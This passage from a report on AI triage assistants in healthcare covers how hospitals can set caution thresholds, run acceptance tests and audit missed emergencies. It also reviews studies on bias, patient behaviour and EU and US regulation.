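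When the estimated risk is close to the threshold, the assistant can ask a question before deciding. In *CATWAY* (2026), a system for robots, an operator fills in a table of how bad each action would be in each situation. The software then carries out the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

A triage service could treat a call to a nurse the same way. Suppose a missed emergency is as bad as 20 unnecessary trips, a call to a nurse is a fifth as bad as one unnecessary trip, and the nurse is always right. Calling the nurse is the best choice for anyone whose chance of an emergency is between 1 and 80 percent. Real nurses make mistakes, which would narrow the range. Even so, a call would be the best choice for so many people that the number of nurses would probably limit how often the service could use it.

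An assistant can keep to a stated caution level only if it recognises when it doesn't know enough, and current models are bad at that. In a study by You et al., five models read partial case histories and chose between asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. Asking for more information was the right choice at 37 of the test's 135 decision points, but the models chose it at between 0 and 10 of them.

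One of the five was Jev, a *decision model* from TypeSafe AI. Decision models, introduced in September 2026, return a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. Jev found 3 of the 37 points when it had to choose among the four actions. When You and colleagues asked it separately whether the information was sufficient, it found 36, but it also asked for more at 54 of the 98 points where there was already enough. Those unnecessary questions would be tiresome for someone with a cold and could be dangerous for someone having a stroke. With a fitted threshold, Jev found 26 of the 37 and asked unnecessarily at 15 of the 98, which is probably a better compromise.

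Decision models make an external threshold easy to apply because they produce the probabilities directly. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 of them on 233 invented cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models chose the correct level for 72.1 percent of the invented cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1 percent of the real ones. They were more useful for spotting emergencies early. The best model had an AUROC of 0.87 using only a person's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers about red-flag symptoms. At a 5 percent error margin, it could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency, though a buyer would still need to know what the 5 percent is a share of.

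Bontrup concludes that decision models should not replace existing triage software but could shorten the questioning. That seems right, because the half of users for whom the model reaches no decision would only have to keep answering questions. If they each needed a nurse instead, a service with 10,000 contacts would have to arrange about 5,000 calls.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), another clinical system also handled about half of cases alone. It kept the 49 percent in which its confidence was at least 0.70 and decided them with 98.5 percent accuracy. Only 4 of its 71 errors were among these cases. In triage, though, handing over low-confidence cases would not catch the confident severe errors that Zhu and colleagues found.

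For most buyers, an external threshold is the best main control, since they can inspect it, change it quickly and fit it to their own patients. A few fixed rules can guard against the most obvious disasters, and the assistant can ask people near the threshold further questions or refer them to a nurse. If the product can't report probabilities, a ratio in the prompt is a reasonable substitute, as long as the buyer tests it.

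### An acceptance test

Before signing a contract, a hospital can test a seller's claim that the hospital can set the product's caution level. It tests the finished product in conversation, on local cases that the seller has not seen. A panel of physicians labels the cases, and the hospital runs all of them at several settings, such as cost ratios of 5, 20 and 50.

The middle two columns show roughly what the earlier system, with an AUROC of 0.96, should produce among 10,000 contacts, 500 of them emergencies. The last two columns show a product that responds too weakly to the requested ratio. It behaves as though the ratio were 10 when the hospital asks for 5, and 30 when the hospital asks for 50.

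| Ratio requested | Emergencies missed, correct response | Unnecessary referrals, correct response | Emergencies missed, weak response | Unnecessary referrals, weak response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 360 | 80 | 630 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,050 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 50 | 25 | 1,870 | 40 | 1,370 |

At a ratio of 20, the two products are identical, so a test at one setting could not tell them apart. The hospital should check the following:

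- **Order.** Raising the ratio should reduce missed emergencies, and nobody whom the product refers at a ratio of 5 should be told to stay at home at 50. Moon ran a similar check on individual questions, and one model gave impossible combinations of answers on up to 40 percent of them. Chatbots also vary by chance, so the hospital should run one setting twice to see how many decisions change anyway.
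- **Size.** The miss rate and false-alarm rate at each setting should be close to what the seller promised.
- **Direction.** Making unnecessary referrals 20 times as bad as missed emergencies, instead of twice as bad, should make the product less cautious. No hospital would use these settings, but they expose a model that reacts to any large number.
- **Wording.** If the prompt sets the level, the results should hold for at least three phrasings of the same instruction.
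- **Estimates.** A patient's estimated chance of an emergency should stay the same when the ratio changes. If it rises with the ratio, the product is confusing how likely an emergency is with how bad it would be to miss one.
- **Complaints.** The hospital should look at breathing problems, chest pain and mental health crises separately, because good results on one can hide bad results on another.

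The test needs plenty of emergencies. If the contract allows a miss rate of 10 percent and the test includes 200 emergencies, the product can miss at most 12 for the hospital to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 10 percent. A product with a true miss rate of 5 percent would pass about four times in five. If 5 percent of contacts are emergencies, the hospital would have to review about 4,000 conversations to find 200. It could instead add emergencies from its own records, since the miss rate doesn't depend on how many patients without emergencies are in the test. The added cases should include patients who looked fairly well at first.

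A product that passes the check on order but fails on size may still be usable. The hospital can find the requested ratio that produces the error rates it wants and use it in the settings. If a product fails on order, the hospital can't rely on its caution control and should judge the product only by its error rates at the setting it plans to use.

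## Auditing an AI triage assistant in use

An acceptance test shows how one version of an assistant performed on one set of cases. Afterwards, the developer may update the model, the hospital may reword the prompt, and different people may start using the service. The hospital therefore has to keep counting missed emergencies and false alarms as long as the assistant is in use.

Trauma centres already audit their triage routinely. They keep a registry of injured patients and their outcomes, review suspicious cases, and can receive a formal mark against them if they neglect this work. A hospital can audit an AI assistant the same way, but it has to search much harder for missed emergencies because most of the people the assistant advises never come to the hospital.

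### The registry and the reviews

The registry should include everyone who describes a current symptom, especially those the assistant tells to stay at home. Leaving people out can distort the error rates, as it did in the Swedish hospitals that Linder and colleagues studied. For each contact, the hospital should keep:

- the whole conversation and any medical records the assistant could see
- the versions of the model and the prompt, and the referral threshold at the time
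- the estimated probability of an emergency, if the product reports one, and the first action it recommended
- the final decision, if a nurse or doctor was involved
- any hospital visit, admission, operation or death in the next three days

Certain events should trigger a review within days, as audit filters do in trauma care. These should include a death or an admission to intensive care after advice to wait. They could also include a second contact within 24 hours with worse symptoms, or a nurse changing the recommended level by two or more. These reviews help staff find the cause of an error, but staff can't use them to calculate a miss rate, because the filters select cases that probably went wrong. To estimate that rate, the hospital needs a separate sample, which it could review every quarter.

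If five physicians each review 1,000 cases at five minutes per case, the review takes about 417 hours of physicians' time. One physician could instead screen all 1,000 and pass 100 doubtful cases to the other four, along with 50 random cases from the rest to check the screening. That would take about 133 hours.

The hospital or an outside body should hold the registry and choose the sample, rather than a seller who loses money when the audit finds missed emergencies.

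### How many emergencies the audit needs

Suppose the contract limits the miss rate to 5 percent. If an assistant misses exactly 5 percent of emergencies, its chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. So if the audit verifies 59 emergencies and the assistant caught them all, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 percent. If 5 percent of contacts are emergencies, the hospital would need to follow up about 1,180 contacts to find 59.

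This is the smallest audit that can show compliance, and it is unfair to good products. An assistant that truly misses only 2 percent of emergencies will catch all 59 about 30 percent of the time, so it would fail seven audits in ten. A larger sample can allow for a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Verified emergencies needed | Contacts to follow up | Chance that an assistant with a 2% miss rate passes |
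|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 3,620 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 6,220 | 90% |

The limit also has to be higher than the miss rate the hospital expects. At operating point A, the more cautious of the two settings compared earlier, the system misses exactly 5 percent of emergencies, so it would fail any of these audits about 19 times in 20. A hospital that wants to run at A needs either a higher limit in the contract or a better system.

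A failed attempt to prove compliance doesn't prove a breach, though. With 59 emergencies, the hospital would need to find at least seven misses before it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was above 5 percent. One to six misses would leave the question open. The contract should specify what happens for each result. If the audit shows compliance, the service continues. If the result is unclear, the hospital keeps adding cases. It should set the rule for judging the running total in advance, because repeated testing gives a bad product extra chances to pass.

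If the audit shows a breach, the hospital should act without further negotiation. It could lower the referral threshold the same day, have nurses handle every contact about the complaint the assistant is failing on, or go back to the previous version. The seller should pay for the extra nurses. A breach of the false-alarm limit needs a consequence too, or the seller could pass every audit of missed emergencies by referring nearly everyone.

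### Finding the emergencies that the assistant missed

False alarms are easy to count because the people referred turn up at the hospital. At point A, the system refers 2,375 of 10,000 contacts, and 1,900 of those have no emergency. An estimate from a random sample of 300 referred people would usually be within about one percentage point of the true false-alarm rate of 20 percent.

Of the 7,625 people the system didn't refer, 25 had emergencies, or about 1 in 300. If physicians review 1,000 of these contacts at random, they will find about three missed emergencies. Even if the hospital knows that the system caught 475 emergencies, three misses in 1,000 reviews are compatible with a miss rate from about 1 to 12 percent, a range too wide to enforce a 5 percent limit.

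One improvement is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the fifth of non-referred contacts with the highest estimated risk contains 20 of the 25 missed emergencies. If physicians review 500 contacts from that fifth and 500 from the rest, they will find about seven of the 25. To estimate the total, the hospital weights each reviewed case by the number of contacts it represents, so a missed emergency counts as about 3 if it came from the high-risk group and about 12 if it came from the rest.

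Shifting the sample further toward high-risk contacts, to 800 of them and 200 others, would turn up about eleven missed emergencies, which is useful for learning what goes wrong. But the estimate of total missed emergencies would be no more precise than with simple random sampling, because it would depend heavily on whether the 200 happened to include a miss.

Risk weighting also relies on the assistant's own estimates, and some models' confidence is as high for severe errors as for correct answers. Auditors should therefore choose some cases by other criteria, such as the complaint, the person's age or a second model's output.

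Linkage to hospital and death records usually helps more. The hospital matches all 7,625 people with later emergency visits, admissions and deaths. Say this flags 150 people, including 18 of the 25 who had an emergency. Physicians review all 150, then 850 of the others at random. With the same 1,000 reviews, the three methods compare like this:

| Method | Missed emergencies found | Typical error in the estimated total of 25 |
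|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3 | 13 |
| Half from the highest-risk fifth | 7 | 10 |
| Linked records, then a random sample | 19 | 7 |

The figures for risk weighting and linkage depend on my assumptions about where the misses are, but linkage has an advantage whenever most missed emergencies lead to a hospital visit. Linkage works well for an insurer or a national health service, which can see visits to many hospitals, but a single hospital sees only the patients who come back to it. The developer of a public chatbot may not know who its users are, although users who connect their medical records could agree to follow-up.

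Asking users what happened is a poor substitute for tracing their outcomes independently, because people in intensive care are less likely to reply than people whose colds went away. If the audit leaves 10 percent of contacts untraced, the hospital should report the miss rate twice, once assuming the untraced people had no missed emergencies and once assuming they had them at several times the rate of the others.

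For rare conditions, auditors can also work backwards from hospital cases. For example, they can take everyone the hospital treated for a stroke, find those who had consulted the assistant first, and check what it advised. This could produce 59 verified emergencies without following up 1,180 contacts, but it will make the assistant look somewhat better than it is, because people it referred were more likely to reach the hospital than people it told to wait.

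### What an average can hide

An assistant with an overall miss rate of 4 percent could still miss a third of strokes if strokes were rare enough. The hospital should report miss rates separately for time-critical conditions such as stroke, sepsis and heart attack, and review every severe error individually, however low the overall rate is.

An audit also needs separate figures for different groups of patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that Black men were 41 percent more likely to be undertriaged than white women in the Californian data that Sax and colleagues studied. An audit that broke down results by race and by sex, but not by both together, could understate a gap like that.

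Small groups are harder to sample. If a group accounts for a tenth of contacts, a random sample would have to include 11,800 people to contain 59 emergencies from that group. Sampling the group more heavily and correcting for this with weights requires fewer people. If an audit tests twenty groups at the usual 5 percent level, one will probably look worse than the rest by chance, so the hospital should check the result on new cases before blaming the product.

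Where nurses can overrule the software, the audit should measure both the software's recommendations and the nurses' final decisions. The number of overrides is not very informative by itself. Nurses who overrule 8 percent of correct recommendations and 9 percent of wrong ones are hardly providing a safeguard. If they instead overrule 3 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones, they are a very good safeguard, and the hospital might reasonably accept a higher miss rate from the software.

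### A label in the record

Some groups that matter don't appear in the usual list of race, sex and age. In October 2026 Jarrett and colleagues published a study of how language models respond to stigmatizing details in a patient's record. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers took emergency records from two academic hospitals, in California and Massachusetts, and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models did much better than chance.

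The researchers then repeated the comparison with 18 kinds of detail added to the records, making 221,556 comparisons, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm with every model and at both hospitals. It switched the model's choice away from the patient who later got worse in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

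These are the largest effects among several models and hospitals, not typical ones. The design may also overstate the harm. As Alexander describes it, the researchers added the detail to the patient who was going to deteriorate, so any detail that lowered a model's estimate of risk would count as harmful. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who look equally ill, a model that used this fact would be wrong about some individuals but right more often overall.

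The researchers also compared neutral with stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more harm in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two versions state different facts in the published examples, so this is weaker evidence of prejudice than it would be if the facts matched. One example pairs "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", and a doctor should treat those two patients differently. Still, injecting heroin that day is hardly a reason to think someone is safer, so a model that moves this patient down the queue is making a mistake.

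An assistant could pass an audit by race and insurance status and still give psychiatric patients too low a priority. Hospitals can test for this cheaply by taking emergencies from the registry, removing any mention of psychiatric history or frequent visits, running the cases again and counting how many recommendations change. They should do the same with patients who had no emergency, to see whether including these details improves the advice for some people while making it worse for others. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before use, because the bias differed between models.

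### When the model or the prompt changes

Any change to the model, the prompt or the threshold can move the operating point. The contract should require the seller to announce changes in advance and to keep the old version running until the hospital has compared the two. If the old version is no longer available, nobody can rerun it to find the cause of an error, which is what happened with ChatGPT Health.

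The best comparison runs both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 400 emergencies from the registry and the new one misses 30. If these totals came from separate sets of patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the new version misses 12 emergencies that the old one caught, and catches only 2 that the old one missed, chance is an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.01). The hospital should review those 12 cases before switching. It should also run the old version twice, as in the acceptance test.

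Replaying old conversations only partly tests a new version of a chatbot that chooses its own questions, because the new version might have asked something else. For a large update, the hospital should repeat the acceptance test with people or software playing the patients, then review more cases than usual for the first few weeks.

### What hospitals have measured so far

The fullest evidence from real use concerns TriageGO, the software that recommends a triage level to nurses. Taylor and colleagues reported its effects in 2025 in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care*, and Levin and colleagues used the same data for their economic study. Three emergency departments in one health system introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site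 with the 180 days after.

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the 19-minute fall in the median stay to the software. The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits without more space or staff. The gain is useful, but a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from other changes in those years, including the pandemic.

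The same figures show why a hospital needs an audit as well. Nurses put 22,769 patients at the two most urgent levels before the change and 22,721 after it, but total visits rose by thousands, so the share of patients at those levels fell from 27.3 to 24.9 percent. Only a review of patients' outcomes could show whether nurses had put any emergencies at level 3.

The economic study also left out the 2.2 percent of patients who went home before staff had decided what to do with them. That makes sense when calculating revenue, but an audit should include them, because a patient the nurse wrongly puts at level 4 may give up waiting and leave.

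Randomised evidence is scarce. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, another five-level scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61 percent lower with the AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). An interval that narrow would normally require around 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups, far more than most emergency departments would see. Better triage saves some lives, but an effect this large from triage alone is hard to believe until another hospital replicates the result.

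Most studies of accuracy don't give an auditor enough information. Ashour, El-Banna and colleagues could not pool sensitivity and specificity in their October 2026 meta-analysis because most studies didn't report them at a stated threshold. Reports of calibration were also too inconsistent to combine. Of the 14 studies of prediction models in the review, they rated one at low risk of bias, six at high risk and seven as unclear. One study reported how sensitivity and specificity changed after several hospitals introduced AI triage software, but it had no control group, and the reviewers judged its risk of bias serious.

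The pooled AUROC was 0.874, with a prediction interval (the range in which a new hospital's result would probably fall) of 0.803 to 0.922. Assuming smooth ROC curves and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, a system at the bottom of that range would catch about 64 percent of emergencies and one at the top about 88 percent. Out of 500 emergencies, the first would miss about 180 people and the second about 60. A hospital can't tell from the published average where in that range the system it buys will fall.

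### What the law requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (SpringLex, 2024). The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of examples from its draft guidelines, counts software that prioritises patients in emergency departments as high-risk. It also counts chatbots that assess how urgently someone contacting a mental health crisis service needs help. In both examples, the software performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis.

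Software that assesses patients clinically may be a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the draft as saying that triage systems may qualify as medical devices, which can make them high-risk by another route. Having a nurse in charge doesn't exempt a product. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, human involvement doesn't affect classification, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

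The route determines when the duties apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market have a grace period. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) puts the deadline for those intended for public authorities in August 2030, so some public hospitals may have until then.

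High-risk systems will need a conformity assessment, a risk management system and registration. These requirements don't specify what miss rate a hospital should accept. The rules also depend on the provider's intended use for the system, according to Mondaq. A general-purpose chatbot that millions of people use for triage may therefore fall outside the high-risk list if its developer never offered it for that purpose.

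American law has a similar gap. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A triage tool that explains its recommendations might qualify, although a nurse with three to five minutes per patient has little time to review the explanation. Software that advises the public doesn't qualify. But software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, so the developer of a general chatbot can argue that the device rules don't apply.

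For now, a hospital that wants to know how many emergencies its assistant misses should write an audit into the contract, including access to the conversations and the right to go back to an earlier version of the assistant. Someone using a public chatbot at home has no such contract and must rely on whatever error rates the developer chooses to measure and publish.

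## Where the comparison with trauma care breaks down

Trauma centres audit triage decisions that medical staff carry out themselves. If a paramedic decides that an injured driver needs a trauma centre, the ambulance takes him there. A chatbot can only give advice, usually to someone it can't examine and will never hear from again. These differences affect which limits a buyer should set and what they should measure.

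### People decide for themselves

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people choose the right care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each had to consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions behind the choice.

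Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, and the control group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times theirs. The gap was smaller for triage, where the models were mediocre even with complete information. They chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

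In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out facts the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, so many people saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it. This is understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct.

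The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, and someone with real chest pain may read the answer more carefully. But the trial also gives buyers a reason not to rely on simulated patients in an acceptance test. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

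Real patients don't simply follow advice either. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,470 adults who used Ada Health's symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. Patients said what care they planned to seek, both before and after reading the checker's report, and the researchers found out what about half of them did next. A third of the patients changed their plans after reading the report. Only 45 percent of the patients whose later behaviour was known carried out the plan they gave after reading it.

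Of 717 patients, 96 planned to seek emergency care before using the checker, and 152 ended up doing so. That is an increase from 13 to 21 percent, although Cotte and colleagues describe emergency visits as reduced in their discussion. Physicians later rated 132 of the emergency visits, and only 39 of these seem to have followed a recommendation to seek emergency care. Some patients, including one with pneumonia, ignored such a recommendation. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the checker influenced patients. Their symptoms may have changed, and the app also offered them convenient appointments.

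A seller could reasonably object that it doesn't control what adults do with its advice, so the contract should keep its limits on the advice itself. But the seller controls how clearly the advice is worded and whether the first line says to go to hospital. The hospital should also measure how many people with emergencies reach care, and test different wordings if many don't.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore advice

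Paramedics keep taking patients to trauma centres no matter how many earlier trips were unnecessary, but chatbot users may stop following the chatbot's advice if it often sends people to hospital unnecessarily. Under setting A, the more cautious of the two compared earlier, the assistant sends 2,375 of 10,000 people to hospital, and one in five of them has an emergency. Under setting B, it sends 875, and nearly half of them have emergencies.

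If 80 percent of people follow the advice at B, 320 of the 400 people correctly referred will reach hospital. A correctly refers 475 people, but if its false alarms reduce the share who follow the advice to below about 67 percent, fewer than 320 will arrive. A would then be worse than B because it would get fewer people who need hospital care there and cause more unnecessary trips.

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Bean and colleagues warn that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard a model's advice. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the topic found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after hearing that it is more accurate than their own judgement. Neither shows whether needless trips to hospital make people ignore later warnings. Some people may never think of the trip as a false alarm, because a normal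 heart tracing can feel worth the money. A developer with returning users could test this by checking whether people are less likely to follow urgent advice after a false alarm.

### What the patient leaves out

A paramedic can take a pulse, press on the patient's abdomen and notice that he is turning grey, while a chatbot usually has only what someone types.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, think this is the main reason language models aren't yet safe to triage the public on their own. They describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it came on as she was lifting a suitcase and reached its worst within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot doesn't ask, and it recommends routine follow-up.

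They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers reduced the history from 100 to 20 percent complete, the share of cases in which the models recognised that they couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2 to 13.8 percent. The models also didn't consider a wider range of diagnoses.

The danger is that a model will treat a symptom nobody mentioned as a symptom the patient doesn't have. Suppose 2 percent of people with a certain kind of headache have a bleed, and that the pain starts suddenly in 80 percent of people with a bleed and 10 percent of those without one. If we don't know how the pain started, the risk is 2 percent. If the patient says it started suddenly, the risk is about 14 percent, and if she says it didn't, the risk is about 0.5 percent. At a cost ratio of 100, the referral threshold is about 1 percent. A model that takes her silence as a "no" will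 therefore keep her at home when it should send her to hospital, or better still, ask. (Her silence may be slightly reassuring, since many people would mention such a sudden pain, but it is much weaker evidence than a "no".)

Sivanathan and colleagues blame training, arguing that no stage of it represents how much worse a missed catastrophe is than a false alarm. That seems too strong, because the models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave more weight to missed emergencies without being told to, and some closely followed a stated ratio of how much worse one error was than the other. But those models were given the relevant facts, so a failure to ask for missing facts may be a separate problem.

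Paramedics also lack information, since they can't see a torn spleen, for example. But a chatbot may have access to years of medical records, and it has time to ask another question because the user isn't bleeding. More questions don't always help, though. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3 percent. By contrast, in a randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that systematically interviewed users about their symptoms before making a diagnosis did better than ones that let the user lead the conversation.

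People may also tell a machine less than they would tell a doctor. Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated symptom reports for either an AI chatbot or a human physician. The reports were less useful for judging urgency when people thought they were writing to an AI.

Differences in how well people describe their symptoms can also make triage unfair. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, recalls Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. Basu worries that triage software is bringing rank back by treating the ability to describe an illness as a sign of medical need. Such software may recognise a typical heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off".

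Much of Basu's evidence concerns nurses, including those in California who undertriaged Black patients more often, so it doesn't show that software would be less fair. But his worry is plausible, because models did worse on patients' own forum posts than on OpenAI's collection of health conversations. Sending everyone who feels "off" to hospital would be a poor solution, because most of them have nothing urgent. The assistant should instead ask them more questions than it asks someone who describes crushing chest pain.

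A specification can require this in two ways. For complaints such as headache, chest pain and breathlessness, it can list questions to ask before advising anyone to stay at home, and require the assistant to treat any missing answer as unknown. It can also require an acceptance test that presents each emergency three times, once with a full history, once with the most important fact missing and once in vague language. When the fact is missing, the assistant should ask for it or refer the patient.

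### Nobody checks on people at home

If a nurse underestimates how ill someone is, the patient is still in a hospital, where staff can check on him again. A trauma patient taken to the wrong hospital has a doctor who could transfer him, though doctors often don't. If a chatbot makes the same mistake and tells someone to go to bed, he may not be checked again until morning.

A missed emergency does more harm at home, where no nurse rechecks the patient. Suppose that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral when nurses recheck everyone who waits, and that the rechecks prevent half the harm. At home, a missed emergency would then be 40 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, so the referral threshold should fall from 4.8 to 2.4 percent. All else being equal, a chatbot for the public should therefore be more cautious than software for an emergency department.

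A developer could instead add human review. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system that reads short messages from patients, often in a mixture of languages. A language model extracts the symptoms, and fixed rules then decide whether they suggest an emergency. The system has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7 percent. Nurses can see which messages it flagged and correct its mistakes.

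The value of this arrangement depends on whether clinicians notice the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted the suggestions.

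Physicians who received only error-free AI suggestions put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those who received some flawed ones. The second group saw three cases with flawed suggestions and three with sound ones. If they did as well as the first group on the cases with sound suggestions, they were still right about 62 percent of the time on the others. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from being misled and how much from not having a correct suggestion.

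Clinicians also accept bad advice at work. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI system made harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59 percent of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

Involving a clinician can still be worthwhile. Cotte and colleagues report that emergency departments identified 83.1 percent of critical illnesses after introducing the software that Taylor and colleagues studied, up from 78.8 percent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, so a hospital could have nurses record a triage level before the software shows its own. This takes a few seconds and gives auditors a record of what the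 nurse thought.

For people at home, the nearest substitute for a nurse checking on them is a message a few hours later asking whether they feel worse. If half of missed emergencies become noticeably worse while there is still time to treat them, and 60 percent of people reply, the message would catch 30 percent of missed emergencies. That would be a real improvement, but it would not replace a nurse, and the sickest people may be the least likely to reply.

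### What people would do without the assistant

A patient who doesn't reach a trauma centre usually reaches another hospital, so the surgeons could compare two known kinds of care. But the alternative to a chatbot might be a nurse's advice line, a search engine, a three-week wait for an appointment or nothing at all. *As patients rely on AI for medical advice, will bots replace care?*, from TechTarget, describes how costs and logistical barriers lead many people to go without care. Many people also want advice when doctors' practices are closed. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes an online triage tool that got 71 percent of its use outside normal business hours.

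Studies disagree about which mistakes people make on their own. Research cited by Cotte and colleagues found that most laypeople can recognise an emergency (82 percent) but overestimate urgency in 65 percent of cases. But among users of the online triage tool who thought they knew what to do, 62 percent reportedly weren't planning to seek a high enough level of care.

The effects of advice are just as mixed. In its review of earlier research, *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes 158,000 consultations with Buoy, a symptom checker. After these consultations, 32 percent of people planned to seek less urgent care and 4 percent planned to seek more urgent care. Nobody checked whether the advice was safe. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports a survey in which 37 percent of people who used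 AI for health said its advice led them not to get care, and 30 percent said it led them to get care.

What a person would do without the assistant can justify either more or less caution. The assistant can help someone who would otherwise ignore her chest pain only by telling her to seek care, while someone already about to leave for the hospital benefits only if it correctly tells her she doesn't need to go. An assistant that refers almost everyone is therefore useful only to people who would otherwise ignore their symptoms.

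If 500 people have emergencies and 82 percent of them would go to hospital without any advice, 410 would go and 90 would stay at home. An assistant with a miss rate of 10 percent tells 50 of the 500 to wait. If everyone follows its advice, and its errors are unrelated to people's own, it persuades 81 of the 90 to go but talks 41 of the 410 out of going, so 40 more people reach hospital overall. In practice, people and software probably both tend to miss subtle cases, which would reduce the 81 and the 41 by the same amount.

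The net result is good, but those 41 people would have been better off without the assistant. An ordinary miss rate does not separate them from the 9 who would have stayed at home anyway. The assistant should ask people what they plan to do before it advises them, as Cotte and colleagues did, and the contract should set a separate, stricter limit on how often it talks people with emergencies out of going to hospital. A person's plan to go is also evidence of how ill she is, since she may feel worse than she can explain.

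Cotte and colleagues' results on this are encouraging but limited. Physicians could rate follow-up visits for 29 of the patients who had planned to seek emergency care and then chose something else, and they judged that 27 of the 29 hadn't needed emergency care. Because the sample is so small, the true share who needed it could be as high as 22 percent.

Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, advises patients not to use public language models for triage for now. The advice makes sense for anyone who can call a nurse, and Bean and colleagues found that the models had no benefit over the methods people already used. The advice is less helpful to someone with nobody to call. Some tools also perform better than the models in Bean and colleagues' trial. Cotte and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kopka and colleagues in which laypeople's triage accuracy rose from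 53.2 to 64.5 percent when they used a symptom checker, without an increase in undertriage.

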